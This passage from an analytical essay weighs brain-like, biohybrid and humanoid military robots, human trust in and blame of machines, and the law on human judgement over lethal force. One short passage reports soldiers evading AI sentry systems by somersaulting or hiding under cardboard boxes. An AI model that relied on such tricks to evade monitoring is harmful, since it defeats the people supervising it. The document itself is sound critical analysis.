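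|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.22, so the neuron fires | 0.79 |

At the slower rate, the charge levels off at about 0.85, so the neuron never fires. It can therefore distinguish fast events from slow ones.

The neuron can also learn, meaning that earlier activity changes how it responds to the same input. Suppose a rule strengthens any connection whose spikes arrive just before the neuron fires, so that each spike now adds 0.6 to the charge. Two spikes in a row bring the charge to 1.08, and the neuron fires after two spikes instead of three.

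Silent neurons use little power, which would help a small drone. *Status of the Operator* (Sharp, 2021) describes an Intel system with 262,000 artificial neurons that ran on tens of milliwatts. Researchers showed that Intel's chips could recognise gestures and learn new smells. At a 2019 workshop, engineers used neuromorphic chips to play table football. They paired the chips with event-based cameras, which react very quickly because they report only changes in brightness. A vehicle parked beside the road with such a camera would detect the man kneeling down but hardly register the rifle once it lay still on the ground.

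### Sharp's "cognitive" weapons

Carolyn Sharp, who wrote her article as a law student at Brigham Young University, thinks autonomous weapons with neuromorphic chips could soon have human-like judgement. She expects them to follow the laws of war better than soldiers or earlier machines.

Critics say that autonomous weapons are too rigid for a changing battlefield. Sharp replies that a neuromorphic weapon would keep learning and could adapt. She adds that the law requires an attacker to carry out a certain analysis but does not require a human to do it. So she concludes that such a weapon could make the judgements that distinction and proportionality require.

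She may be right about the law, but a system that can adapt doesn't necessarily judge well. The spiking neuron adapted when its connection grew stronger, but that change didn't in itself make its new response better than the old one. A network improves only if something indicates which responses to strengthen. Table football provides that signal, because the ball either goes into the goal or it doesn't. For proportionality, people would have to judge which responses were better, and they often disagree. A weapon that learned from its own missions might also learn the wrong lesson. If the vehicle shot the man with the rifle and met no further resistance, it might strengthen the connections that had led it to fire.

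Sharp acknowledges that the technology is at an early stage, that engineers have few good ways to train spiking networks, and that these networks are less accurate than conventional ones in some settings. She also does not expect them to reproduce emotion. She suggests that if critics want compassion in war, armies could look for it when they recruit and promote the people who deploy the weapons. This advice is sensible, but it applies equally to weapons with ordinary chips.

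In 2013 an opinion piece in USNI News presented SyNAPSE, a DARPA project to build brain-like hardware with electronic synapses, as the next step towards autonomous machines. However, the language models that later played commanders in war games ran on conventional chips.

### Giordano's argument and his warning

James Giordano, who directs a centre for disruptive technology at the US National Defense University, makes a more cautious case in the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Strategic Insights* (2025). He thinks current military AI works too much like a chain in which one input triggers one process, so it may fail badly in situations its designers did not foresee. He describes three features of the brain that neuromorphic systems could share:

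- *Criterial causation*, a term from the neuroscientist Peter Tse, means that a system acts only when its inputs together meet certain criteria. The spiking neuron's threshold is a very simple criterion. A vehicle might combine camera images, intercepted messages, people's behaviour and its orders before it decided on a target.
- *Historical causation* means that experience changes those criteria, as it did when the neuron's connection grew stronger.
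- *Semantic causation* means that the system responds to what a signal means in its context. The same intercepted message could be routine on one day and a sign of an attack on another.

A vehicle with these features might treat the rifle as less of a threat once it was on the ground and the man was using both hands to tie a bandage. This is closer to how a good soldier would see the scene than anything in Arkin's governor. But these features don't require a brain-like chip. A large language model also combines many inputs and processes the same word differently depending on context, and engineers can let a conventional network keep learning.

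Giordano warns that a system shaped by its own history may be hard to audit, modify or reset. It may also interpret a signal in a way no human would. He recommends using such systems first for intelligence analysis and decision support, where people make the final decision, and extending their autonomy gradually.

Sharp instead expects neuromorphic weapons to be easier to understand, mainly because they can report how uncertain they are. But if the vehicle reported an 85 percent probability that the man was a fighter, an officer still wouldn't know how it reached that figure or whether the figure was justified. Engineers can also add such estimates to conventional networks, according to the Intel material that Sharp quotes. She cites a developer who says that users can see which nodes in a synaptic network were active. That would explain the neuron in the table, but a list of the thousands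 that fired in a larger network would explain very little.

Giordano's warning is more convincing, especially for a weapon that keeps learning after its tests. An army might complete all the tests that a standard like Lucas's requires, but if the vehicle's connections changed in its first week of deployment, the results would no longer describe it accurately. Engineers could stop the learning before deployment, but the weapon would lose the adaptability that Sharp and Giordano value most.

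### Why a brain-like structure is not enough

A brain made of spiking neurons does not guarantee good judgement. Cockroaches have such brains, and so did the coordinator on the Vincennes, who misread his screen. Human judgement depends on how a particular brain has developed and what it has learned, and designers copy neither when they build a chip that signals the way neurons do. Even if they did copy both, Evans's objection would apply, since they might reproduce the brain's mistakes too.

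Researchers also routinely simulate spiking networks on ordinary computers. The simulation may be slower and use more power, but it can produce the same outputs, so a network that makes bad decisions about targets on one machine will make them on the other. Some philosophers believe that consciousness depends on what a brain is made of, but that view gives little reason to treat brain-like chips differently from ordinary ones, since both are made of silicon.

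Neuromorphic systems therefore do save power and react quickly, at least on small tasks, but the idea that they could exercise human-like judgement is speculation. Neither Sharp nor Giordano reports a test in which such a system decided whom to attack.

### Neurons that learned to play Pong

Living neurons avoid the problem of imitation because they are the real thing. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected a layer of brain cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. Their system, DishBrain, used about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos or about a million human cells grown from stem cells. The cells lived on a chip covered in electrodes, and the game worked like this:

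1. Pulses at eight electrodes represented the ball. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the rate of the pulses, from 4 to 40 a second, indicated how far away it was.
2. Software measured the cells' activity in other areas of the chip. More activity in some areas moved the paddle up, and more in others moved it down.
3. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a short, regular burst of pulses.
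4. When it missed, they received four seconds of random pulses, and the next ball set off in a random direction.

The team was testing the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act in ways that make their surroundings more predictable. If the theory applies to neurons in a dish, the cells should change their activity to avoid the random pulses, which they could do in this game only by hitting the ball.

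The team ran 399 sessions, mostly with mouse or human cells. The controls were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulation that moved the paddle at random. Only the mouse and human cultures that received information about the ball improved. Their rallies were longer in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five, and in those last 15 minutes they were longer than any control group's. They also missed fewer balls outright. The human cells started out worse than the chips without cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start.

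In another experiment, the team either replaced the random pulses after a miss with silence or let the ball keep bouncing as if nothing had happened. Only cultures that received the original feedback improved significantly, so information about the ball was not enough on its own.

Even the improved cultures played poorly. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session. Eight seconds of random pulses and rest followed each miss, which leaves about nine seconds of play per rally. The cultures outperformed three standard learning algorithms that were each given only 70 rallies to train on. Such algorithms normally train for much longer, so the result suggests that neurons learn from less experience, not that they would beat a fully trained program. Some of the researchers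 work for Cortical Labs, which developed DishBrain, so independent teams should repeat the comparison.

The word "sentience" in the title of the 2022 paper caused more controversy than the results. Kagan and colleagues define it as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, but most people take it to mean having feelings. In 2023, neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı disputed the paper's claims of intelligence and sentience in the same journal. The original team acknowledges that the cultures did not reliably remember what they had learned from one day to the next, and that some of its conclusions are tentative because stimulation differed between the control experiments.

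The most important detail for a weapons designer is that the researchers decided hitting the ball was good, by choosing what feedback followed a hit and what followed a miss. They could have used the same feedback to reward missing. A designer could likewise try to train neurons to steer a vehicle towards people or away from them, and the neurons would have no moral preference for either.

### Robots with living controllers

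In 2008, Kevin Warwick and his colleagues at the University of Reading had already used cultured rat neurons to control a small wheeled robot. The neurons grew on an array of electrodes linked to the robot by radio. When the robot's ultrasonic sensors detected a wall, a computer stimulated the culture through one electrode, and activity at another made the robot turn. The team had searched for a pair of electrodes where stimulating one reliably produced activity at the other, so some of the robot's success came from their choice of connection. The DishBrain team, by contrast, fixed its areas in advance.

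These experiments show that living neurons can control a simple machine, but not that they would be better than a chip for a weapon. Living parts would also make a weapon harder to certify. In *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*, Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues (2024) discuss biohybrid robots, which combine living cells, tissue or animals with artificial parts. They point out that nobody has precise laws for predicting how living cells will behave, so two robots made in exactly the same way may still differ.

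An army would therefore have to test each living controller separately, as it does with dogs. It would also have to feed the cells and replace them when they died.

### Steered insects

Insects have many abilities that robots of the same size lack, such as crossing rubble, righting themselves after a fall and finding their own energy. Researchers have tried to use these abilities since the late 1990s. *The world's 9 weirdest real-life cyborg insects* (Burns, 2026) describes hawkmoths that received electrodes as pupae, so the adults emerged with the wires in their flight muscles. Another team steered flower beetles with six electrodes in their flight muscles and the parts of the brain that process vision.

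The German company SWARM Biotactics uses Madagascar hissing cockroaches. According to Jacobs, in *A German startup is turning cockroaches into cyborg spies*, each insect carries up to 15 grams of equipment, which can include a camera, a microphone or a small radar. A cockroach tends to turn away from anything that touches one of its antennae, so a pulse from an electrode on that antenna can make it turn. A person can steer a single insect by hand, and the company is developing software to guide whole swarms.

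Spektrum's *Cyborg-Insekten* describes a navigation backpack that steers cockroaches over rough ground. The operator chooses the direction. The cockroaches climb readily if left to place their own feet, so the designers don't have to understand how a cockroach climbs, let alone how a human would.

The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, have begun trials of steered cockroaches for reconnaissance. In April 2026 their Cyber Innovation Hub published videos of the insects scouting a building at the army's reconnaissance school in Munster. *Kämpfen mit Kakerlaken* (Wiegold, 2026) quotes the hub as saying that soldiers usually have to approach a place to find out what is there, and that the insects could gather this information first.

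The company's chief executive, Stefan Wilhelm, goes further in Geekweek's *Żywe drony w służbie NATO. Sojusz testuje roje bioelektronicznych owadów*, saying that NATO customers including the Bundeswehr have already deployed the insects after field tests in Europe and the United States. The hub describes its own work with the company as testing, so the trial is well established but the deployment rests on the seller's word. Wilhelm also says, in The Indian Express' *AI warfare*, that production will scale "through breeding, not factories". Breeding would supply the cockroaches, but someone would still have to make and attach the backpacks.

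A cockroach that only carries a camera is not an autonomous weapon, but it might prevent some input errors. It could crawl up to the man with the rifle and show whether he was wearing a medic's red cross, which a vehicle further down the road might not see. A person or a program would still have to decide what to do about him.

That would still be true if the insect were armed. SWARM Biotactics has shown cockroaches carrying explosives in a promotional video, though Wiegold reports no sign that the Bundeswehr has tested this. An operator or software in the backpack would choose a steered cockroach's victim, whereas an attack dog chooses its own. If software made the choice, its designer would again have to decide whether to model it on a soldier, a legal code or something simpler, and copying an animal's way of moving would not settle that.

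### Could the component be wronged?

Arkin's argument that an army can sacrifice its robots assumes that destroying one harms nobody except its owner. If the system controlling a robot could suffer, there would be a moral reason not to send it into danger, and perhaps not to train it.

Some of DishBrain's inventors discussed that question with bioethicists two years before it had any practical importance for armies. SpaceWar's *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?* (2023) reports that their paper cites the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought the important question about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. Tamra Lysaght, a co-author, concludes that a biological computer with human-like intelligence would not necessarily have moral status.

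Conversely, a controller might be able to suffer without being able to understand a moral reason, as is probably true of many animals. This would be the worst combination for a weapon. The army would have a new moral problem, because it would owe the component some consideration, but it still could not hold the component responsible for anything or solve the problem that troubles Purves and his co-authors.

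There is no good evidence that a single layer of cultured neurons can suffer. DishBrain's cells changed their activity after random pulses, but a system can learn to avoid something without finding it unpleasant. Suffering is a more pressing concern for insects, which have whole brains and sense organs. Wilhelm says his company's process is painless and that the cockroaches have to live well to perform well. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and scientists disagree about whether insects feel pain.

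Mestre and colleagues found that researchers have paid little attention to such questions. Of 1,648 publications on biohybrid devices, only 11 used a word such as "ethics" in the title, abstract or keywords, and some of those were about other subjects. They also imagine household robots made partly of muscle and nerve tissue that grow more complex every year until their owners wonder whether the robots feel pain. This is speculation, but the difficulty is real, because no single improvement would show the makers that they had gone too far.

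### Altering the soldier

An army that wants calmer or more alert fighters could try to change its soldiers. They could still act for moral reasons, so this approach would avoid the objection that machines cannot. It also doesn't require a theory of how to build judgement, because soldiers already have some.

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, distinguished "assisted" operations, in which computers and sensors help people perform better, from "enhanced" ones, which involve genetic modification. Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef On Boosted Humans & Robot Weapons* reports that he said the Pentagon was thinking in terms of assistance and called genetic modification "really, really troubling". General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking American officer, raised similar doubts about implanting electronics in people and called for an international debate.

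Work's distinction leaves out drugs, which armies have used for decades. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot in Afghanistan mistook gunfire from a Canadian training exercise for an attack and bombed the troops, killing four. He and his flight leader had taken amphetamines that the Air Force issued to keep pilots awake. Their lawyers argued that the pills might have impaired their judgement, which the Air Force disputed. Stimulants keep people awake, but a pilot needs more than wakefulness to judge a situation well.

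Changing moral feelings would be harder. A drug that reduced anger might seem attractive given what the 2006 survey found about angry troops, but if it also reduced pity, it would make a soldier more like the sociopath in Purves and colleagues' example. Heather Harrison Dinniss and Jann Kleffner, two legal scholars whom Sharp quotes, worry that increasing empathy could leave soldiers unfit for combat. They note that the law lets a soldier kill an enemy but requires him to treat the same man humanely once he is wounded.

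A soldier's empathy would therefore need to change within a few seconds, and no known drug or implant can do this. Better training and shorter tours are less drastic ways to change soldiers, and they avoid the question of whether someone under orders can freely consent to an implant.

### Does biological weapons law apply?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins" unless the types and quantities are justified by peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. It also bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. It does not define "biological agents", so someone could argue that a cockroach or a dish of neurons is one.

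The argument is probably wrong for the systems that exist today. Lawyers usually understand the convention to cover things that do harm through their biological effects, such as infection or poisoning. A cockroach with a camera does no such harm, and one with explosives would kill by blast. Neurons that steered a missile would do the work of a computer chip. The ordinary laws of war, including distinction and proportionality, would govern these weapons.

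In 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo. The Biological Weapons Convention now clearly forbids preparing such an attack, but a programme's purpose can be harder to judge. DARPA's Insect Allies programme aimed to use insects to carry gene-altering viruses to crops in the field. DARPA said it wanted to protect American crops from drought, disease and attack, but in 2018 a group of scientists and lawyers argued in *Science* that other countries might see the programme as a breach of the convention.

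Most states also have to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, whatever the weapons are made of, to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. For a missile steered by living cells, reviewers would have to decide how much they could learn about other missiles from testing one, since the cells in each might behave differently.

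## Robots that look or act human, and how people respond

A cockroach carrying a camera can do a scout's job without looking human. Phantom, a robot made by the San Francisco start-up Foundation Future Industries, is shaped like a soldier but can't yet do much of a soldier's job. The first model, the MK-1, weighs 80 kilograms and has two legs, two hands and a dark visor in place of a face. The company sent two of them to Ukraine in February 2026.

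A robot with this shape could run Arkin's governor or a language model, or a person could control it remotely. In each case, its appearance can change how the people around it behave, and in a war those changes can get some of them killed.

### Two Phantoms in Ukraine

The robots mainly did logistical work in dangerous areas, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, which relays a CNBC report. The trials also covered reconnaissance, such as mapping the inside of buildings, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, which relays a Euronews report. There is no public evidence that either robot fired a weapon.

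The trial showed that the MK-1 needed stronger joints, more running time and a way to get up after a fall, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2*. The company says its second model, the MK-2, fixes most of these problems.

| | MK-1 | MK-2, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Load | About 20 kg in CNBC's report, 25 to 30 kg in Euronews's | 80 to 91 kg |
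| Rain and dust | No protection | Protected |
| After a fall | Cannot get up | Can get up |
| Running time | Too short for large-scale use | About six hours |
| Cost | About $150,000 each | Materials and parts cost half as much |

Twenty kilograms is less than many infantry soldiers carry on their backs. The robot also often falls over. *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a Time magazine report reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), describes a Phantom collapsing more than once during the reporter's visit to the company.

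Foundation's plans for arming the robot are unclear. Its co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine, told Time that he wants Phantom to handle "any kind of weapon that a human can". In June 2026 the chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told the BBC that the testing in Ukraine included weaponisation, according to Hiru News' reprint of the story, *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*. A month later he told Euronews that he expected to start testing weapons "as early as next year". By November, RBC-Ukraine reported that the company was concentrating its military work on logistics, though it might build armed versions if the US military asked for them.

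Pathak says a human should approve any use of lethal force, but he allows exceptions, such as when firing without approval might prevent a catastrophe. A Phantom that could choose and attack a target under those exceptions would be an autonomous weapon, even if it needed human approval for every other attack.

There are also reasons to doubt that Foundation can deliver. It has talked of building 30,000 or 40,000 robots a year, but it failed to pay its staff on 30 October 2026, according to UA.News' *Foundation failed to pay salaries, CEO borrowed $4.6 million from company*. According to the same article, which relays CNBC's reporting, the $24 million in Pentagon contracts often credited to Foundation belonged to Boardwalk Robotics, which Foundation bought in late 2024.

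Others in the field are not treating the Phantom trial as a breakthrough. *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (Parakilas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, called for the first confirmed battlefield result with a humanoid robot within six months. This suggests he did not think the Phantoms had already achieved one.

### Bodies for places built for people

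Foundation's main argument for giving robots a human shape is that people have built doors, stairs, vehicles and guns to fit human bodies. LeBlanc argues that a robot with good enough hands could use the American stock of heavy machine guns, grenade launchers and Humvees without modifying them. He also thinks humanoids could enter places that drones can't, such as low bunkers.

This is a sensible argument for giving a robot hands, but the robot doesn't need a whole human body to use them. Bomb-disposal robots have opened doors for years with a single arm mounted on tracks. Legs are more expensive. Phantom uses about 20 motors to move, and a small fault in one of them can disable it. Parakilas argues that wheeled and tracked robots, which already carry supplies and evacuate the wounded in Ukraine, are simpler, cheaper and lower to the ground. Being low matters a great deal when drones are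 searching for anything that moves.

Dean Fankhauser, whose firm runs a marketplace for humanoid robots and so has no obvious reason to undersell them, told the BBC that commercial models can barely pack boxes in a warehouse or open a door. He thinks four-legged robots cross rough ground more quickly and efficiently, but acknowledges that the comparison could change within five or ten years. A humanoid that climbed stairs reliably would be useful in a city, but for now the practical case for a human body is unproven indoors and weak outdoors.

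Pathak argues that humanoids make sense only for missions that need care, because an army bent on mass destruction would find a bomb cheaper. He says they could spare civilians and buildings that an air strike would destroy. A robot that searches a house might do less damage than a bomb that flattens it, but once inside, it has to tell a fighter from a householder at a distance of a few metres. Time's report gives the example of a child who runs towards the robot holding open scissors. A person would see at once that the child was little threat. A human shape helps the robot enter the places where fighters and civilians are hardest to tell apart, but it does not make the robot any better at distinguishing them.

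### Glances, nods and shared work

A better argument for human-like design is that it can help soldiers and machines communicate and work together. The philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio and his colleagues Jai Galliott and Eduardo Sandoval take this view in *Saving Private Robot*, though they also take the risks of anthropomorphism seriously.

When one soldier in a section moving down a street stops and looks up at a window, the others know he has noticed something and roughly where it is. Nobody has to speak or look at a screen. A robot that turned a head towards whatever its cameras were tracking would give its team the same information, and they could read it without training.

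Cynthia Breazeal, who built Kismet, tested something similar in 2005 with Leonardo, a furry robot that looks more like an animal than a person. Volunteers used speech and gestures to guide it through a simple physical task. With some of them, Leonardo also gave small unprompted signals, such as a shift of gaze or a shrug, that showed what it was attending to or had failed to understand. These volunteers found the robot easier to understand, worked more efficiently and recovered better from misunderstandings.

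The experiment took place in a laboratory, so it provides little evidence of how much a robot's glance would help in combat. It does suggest that human mannerisms are useful for what they signal rather than for making a robot resemble a person, since Leonardo does not have a human shape. The signals also helped because they were accurate. Leonardo shrugged only when its software had failed to interpret what the person wanted, so the volunteers could rely on the shrug.

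People can sometimes communicate through a machine with no human features. In January 2026, three wounded Russian soldiers came out of a building and surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot that Time's report compares to a small tank. They probably assumed that a person was watching through its camera. A face would have added nothing, and it might have obscured what mattered to them, which was whether a person was watching.

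### Taking a robot for a person

Legal scholars Kamil Mamak and Kaja Kowalczewska argue in *Military robots should not look like humans* (2023) that human likeness undermines the main reason for sending robots to war, which is to reduce human deaths. They warn that people may mistake a robot for a human being, or grow so attached to a robot that they risk their own lives for it.

Soldiers are likely to mistake humanoid robots for people, and people for robots, because they often see figures only briefly, from far away, in smoke or through a thermal camera. A medic might run into the open to reach a fallen figure and find a machine. An attacker might fire at a person after mistaking them for a robot. Soldiers who have spent a month fighting humanoids would have learned to shoot at upright shapes without much thought, and might then shoot a farmer.

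Foundation treats part of this confusion as a selling point. LeBlanc suggests that Phantom's heat signature, which resembles a person's, could mislead enemy surveillance. Decoys are generally lawful, and armies have long used dummy tanks and soldiers. It would be unlawful to have a humanoid fake surrender and then attack whoever came to capture it, because this abuses a protection that real soldiers depend on. But even a lawful decoy makes it harder for the other side to tell people from machines, and an army that makes its robots harder for enemy sensors to identify also makes nearby civilians harder to identify.

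A humanlike robot could endanger the man with the rifle. Suppose a Phantom MK-1 has tripped and can't get up. From 50 metres away at dusk, he may mistake it for a wounded comrade and walk out unarmed in front of an enemy vehicle to save it. He would not do this for a toppled robot on tracks.

Mamak and Kowalczewska's argument about mistaken identity is stronger than their argument about attachment. Cameras and eyes can't always distinguish a humanlike robot from a person, and designers can prevent most of these mistakes by giving the robot a different shape. The argument about attachment depends on how soldiers feel and whether they act on those feelings, and the evidence on that is mixed.

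### What bomb-disposal teams told Julie Carpenter

What we know about soldiers' feelings towards robots in the field comes mostly from Julie Carpenter's doctoral research at the University of Washington. She interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman, from every branch of the armed forces. They used small remote-controlled robots on tracks, with a camera and a gripping arm, to approach bombs so that no person had to.

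The operators told the researcher firmly that the robots were tools. But many had named their robots, often after celebrities or their wives or girlfriends, and some had painted the name on the side. They described anger, frustration and sometimes sadness when a bomb destroyed a robot. An operator might say he was angry at losing an important piece of equipment and then add "poor little guy". Some operators also saw the robot as an extension of themselves, and teammates could tell who was driving it from the way it moved.

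Carpenter asked whether any of this affected their work. They said it did not, and that the prospect of losing a robot did not influence their decision to send it towards a bomb. This is limited evidence against the fear that soldiers will die for their machines. Twenty-three volunteers may not be typical, and they described their own conduct from memory, while Carpenter didn't watch them work. Bomb-disposal technicians also have professional reasons to say that sentiment never affects a decision, and they may believe it even when it isn't quite true. Carpenter remained concerned that attachment could affect decisions as robots became more lifelike.

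At least one officer has acted on such a feeling. In 2007 the Washington Post described a robot that the physicist Mark Tilden had built to clear mines by stepping on them. It was more than a metre long and looked like a stick insect. At a test in Arizona, it lost one leg after another and kept dragging itself forward until the colonel in charge ordered a stop. He called the test inhumane, treating damage to a machine as though it were an injury. Nobody was in danger, so stopping lost only a little time.

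Neither the insect nor the bomb-disposal robots looked human, so a designer can't prevent attachment just by leaving off the face. But human qualities do seem to strengthen it. In 2019 Sari Nijssen and her colleagues gave volunteers imaginary dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a human-like robot or an obvious machine. The more human the researchers made the robot, particularly through stories that gave it thoughts and feelings, the less willing people were to sacrifice it. Some let the imaginary humans come to harm to protect the robot. The choices had no real consequences, and trained soldiers might choose differently, but the results make Mamak and Kowalczewska's worry harder to dismiss.

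The bomb-disposal teams also worked in conditions that made it easier to stay detached from their robots. The robots went ahead alone while the people stayed back, and everyone knew that a robot's job was to be blown up in someone's place. Soldiers would find it much harder to leave behind a humanoid that had patrolled beside them for months and dragged a wounded man to safety. An army could deal with part of this problem through training, for example by forbidding soldiers to cross open ground under fire to recover a robot and rehearsing that rule until they followed it without debate.

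### Misplaced trust

When a robot is armed, believing that it understands the situation is probably a more dangerous mistake than feeling sorry for it. In *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (2024), James Johnson, who studies strategy at the University of Aberdeen, argues that soldiers who see a machine as a teammate may trust it beyond its abilities. They may also treat it as a moral agent, which makes the responsibility of the people who sent it less clear.

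Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at a non-profit research institute in Florida, told the BBC that the human form gives "an impression of human-level capability", but that these systems can't yet handle open-ended uncertainty. He mentioned soldiers who got past AI systems by turning somersaults or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. A human sentry would find someone hidden under a box more suspicious than someone walking normally, and people will tend to assume that a robot sentry with a head and two legs would too.

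Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, worries that as human-like machines become common in shops and homes, civilians may come to see them as familiar and trustworthy, and so fail to recognise an armed one as dangerous. Armed humanoids may be frightening enough to prevent this mistake, but her prediction is plausible for children who have grown up with friendly ones.

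People can also place too much trust in machines that don't look human. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had 26 volunteers follow a wheeled guide robot to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had watched it lose its way minutes earlier. Patriot crews trusted a computer that had no body. Removing human features would therefore leave much of the problem in place, and an army that removed them might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

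Human likeness changes the kind of competence people assume a machine has. The Patriot crews thought their computer could classify a flight path, but nobody supposed that it would feel reluctant to kill two airmen. If a robot has a face, speaks calmly and nods, soldiers may expect it to feel that reluctance, or assume that it would stop if it saw a child. Medics in the In the Moment experiments preferred algorithms that shared their priorities, but the researchers had measured whether those priorities matched. A reassuring manner can produce the same preference even when the priorities differ.

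### Blaming a machine for a missile strike

Psychologists have tested whether people treat machines as moral decision-makers. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz ran three surveys about a military dilemma. A missile strike on a terrorist compound would endanger a child, but cancelling it would leave the terrorists free to attack. Each participant read that a human drone pilot, an artificial intelligence or an autonomous drone had either launched the missile or cancelled the strike, then judged how much blame the agent deserved.

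Seventy-two percent of those who read about the artificial intelligence were comfortable judging it morally, compared with 51 percent of those who read about the drone. People who refused tended to object that a machine can't be blamed. Both agents faced the same choice, so the label seems to have made much of the difference, perhaps because people associate "artificial intelligence" with a mind and "drone" with an aircraft.

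Among those willing to judge the machines, more than 80 percent said that the agent should launch the missile, and they held humans and machines to the same standard. But they blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, whereas the machine's decision made less difference to how much they blamed it. Malle and his colleagues suggest that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, so his superiors' approval helped to justify launching, and he lost that protection if he cancelled. People were less inclined to think of a machine as having superiors whose approval could excuse it.

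Nearly everyone is willing to judge a human pilot, but the results for the drone include only about half of the people who read about it. This weakens the comparison, because those who refused to judge the drone might have put all the blame on the commander. The participants were also members of the public reading a short story, not officers reviewing an actual strike.

Later experiments show that the pattern depends on the situation. In 2025 Malle, Scheutz and several colleagues published 13 studies using versions of the trolley problem, with 7,670 participants in the United States and Japan. People again applied similar standards to humans and robots, but this time they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. The researchers thought that people might sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice but not with a robot. Their evidence for this explanation was mixed.

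People do not consistently blame machines more or less than humans. In the strike case, a human who held back could no longer use his orders as an excuse. In the trolley case there were no orders, and people were more understanding of the human who held back than of the robot that did. To predict how the public would react to a particular weapon, a designer would have to test that weapon in its intended role.

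In an earlier experiment, Malle and colleagues (2016) described a robot facing the trolley problem, keeping its abilities the same and varying only its picture. The picture alone changed how people assigned blame: they judged a mechanical-looking robot differently from a human, but the difference disappeared when the robot looked humanoid. This is a single line of work using pictures rather than real robots, but it is the most direct evidence that a human-like body encourages people to judge a machine as they would a person, whether or not it is a moral agent.

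Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, an example they took from Robert Sparrow. Many participants were willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the people involved. This supports Johnson's fear about blurred responsibility better than anything in the drone surveys. Blaming the weapon may reduce the blame on a commander who could have kept it at base. A court should not reason this way, but judges, members of military panels and voters have the same intuitions as other people, and an army with something to hide might find it convenient to blame a machine with a name and a face.

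### What to copy, feature by feature

A human-like signal helps cooperation when it corresponds to something the machine is doing. A head or pointer that turns towards whatever the cameras are tracking lets soldiers see what that is and notice when the machine has missed something. A gesture for "order not understood" is also useful, provided the software can detect when it has failed to interpret an order. Hands help a robot open doors and handle ammunition boxes, and are unlikely to make people think it has a conscience.

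Whether a military robot should use speech is harder to judge. Soldiers can give spoken orders without taking their eyes off the street, but fluent speech suggests that the machine understands, even when its words don't affect what it does. A short fixed phrase, such as "target not identified", gives soldiers what they need. A voice that expresses concern for civilians would suggest that the machine cares about them, which it doesn't.

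Of a robot's human-like features, displays of emotion are the hardest to justify. Arkin's ethical adaptor raises a guilt value when a strike does more harm than the robot predicted, and disables weapons when that value passes a threshold. An engineer could connect the value to a face, so that the robot looked ashamed. The soldiers beside it might then feel that it had learned its lesson, as a remorseful comrade might have, even though only a number had changed. A line of text reading "bombs disabled: casualty estimate was wrong" would describe what happened more accurately, though it would move them less.

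Giving a military robot a fully human shape brings too little benefit to justify the confusion it causes. If a task needs hands, a designer can mount them on a tracked vehicle, and soldiers will probably still give it a name. The human shape has the most effect on people who know nothing about the machine. For example, a man bandaging a stranger at the roadside would probably run from a vehicle that swung a gun towards him. If a humanoid robot looked at the bandage and nodded, he might take the nod as a promise not to harm him and stay where he was.

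## What states require: human judgement in law and the 2026 Geneva talks

Most law and military policy starts with the officer who sends the robot. People have to supply the judgement, so the machine does not need to have any. If a robot nods at a man by the roadside, he might be able to hold the officer who sent it to account, but the nod is not a promise and he could not hold the robot to one.

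Arkin and Lucas want to compare machines with soldiers. Tests could in principle show whether a machine judges as well as a person, but they cannot settle who ought to make the decision. Even if a program reached correct verdicts more often than juries do, many defendants would still want a jury.

### Asaro on who may decide to kill

The philosopher Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, thinks nobody may hand the decision to use lethal force to an automated process, however accurate it is.

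Asaro starts from the difficulty of applying the laws of war. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and Red Cross guidance sets three tests for this: the act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. A man who shoots at looters to protect his family fails the third test, but an attacker has to understand what he is doing and why to see this. Asaro notes that the Red Cross calls these tests guidelines because they help a person judge without replacing that person's judgement.

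Asaro then compares killing in war with a trial. Due process lets a defendant question whether a rule fits his case and appeal to someone who can understand the answer. Software would take this away even if it always reached the right verdict. Asaro argues that a killing no human has considered is arbitrary in the same way, and so violates the victim's human rights. A commander, who must go on supervising his subordinate, may pass authority to him only because the subordinate also takes responsibility for what he does, which a weapon cannot do.

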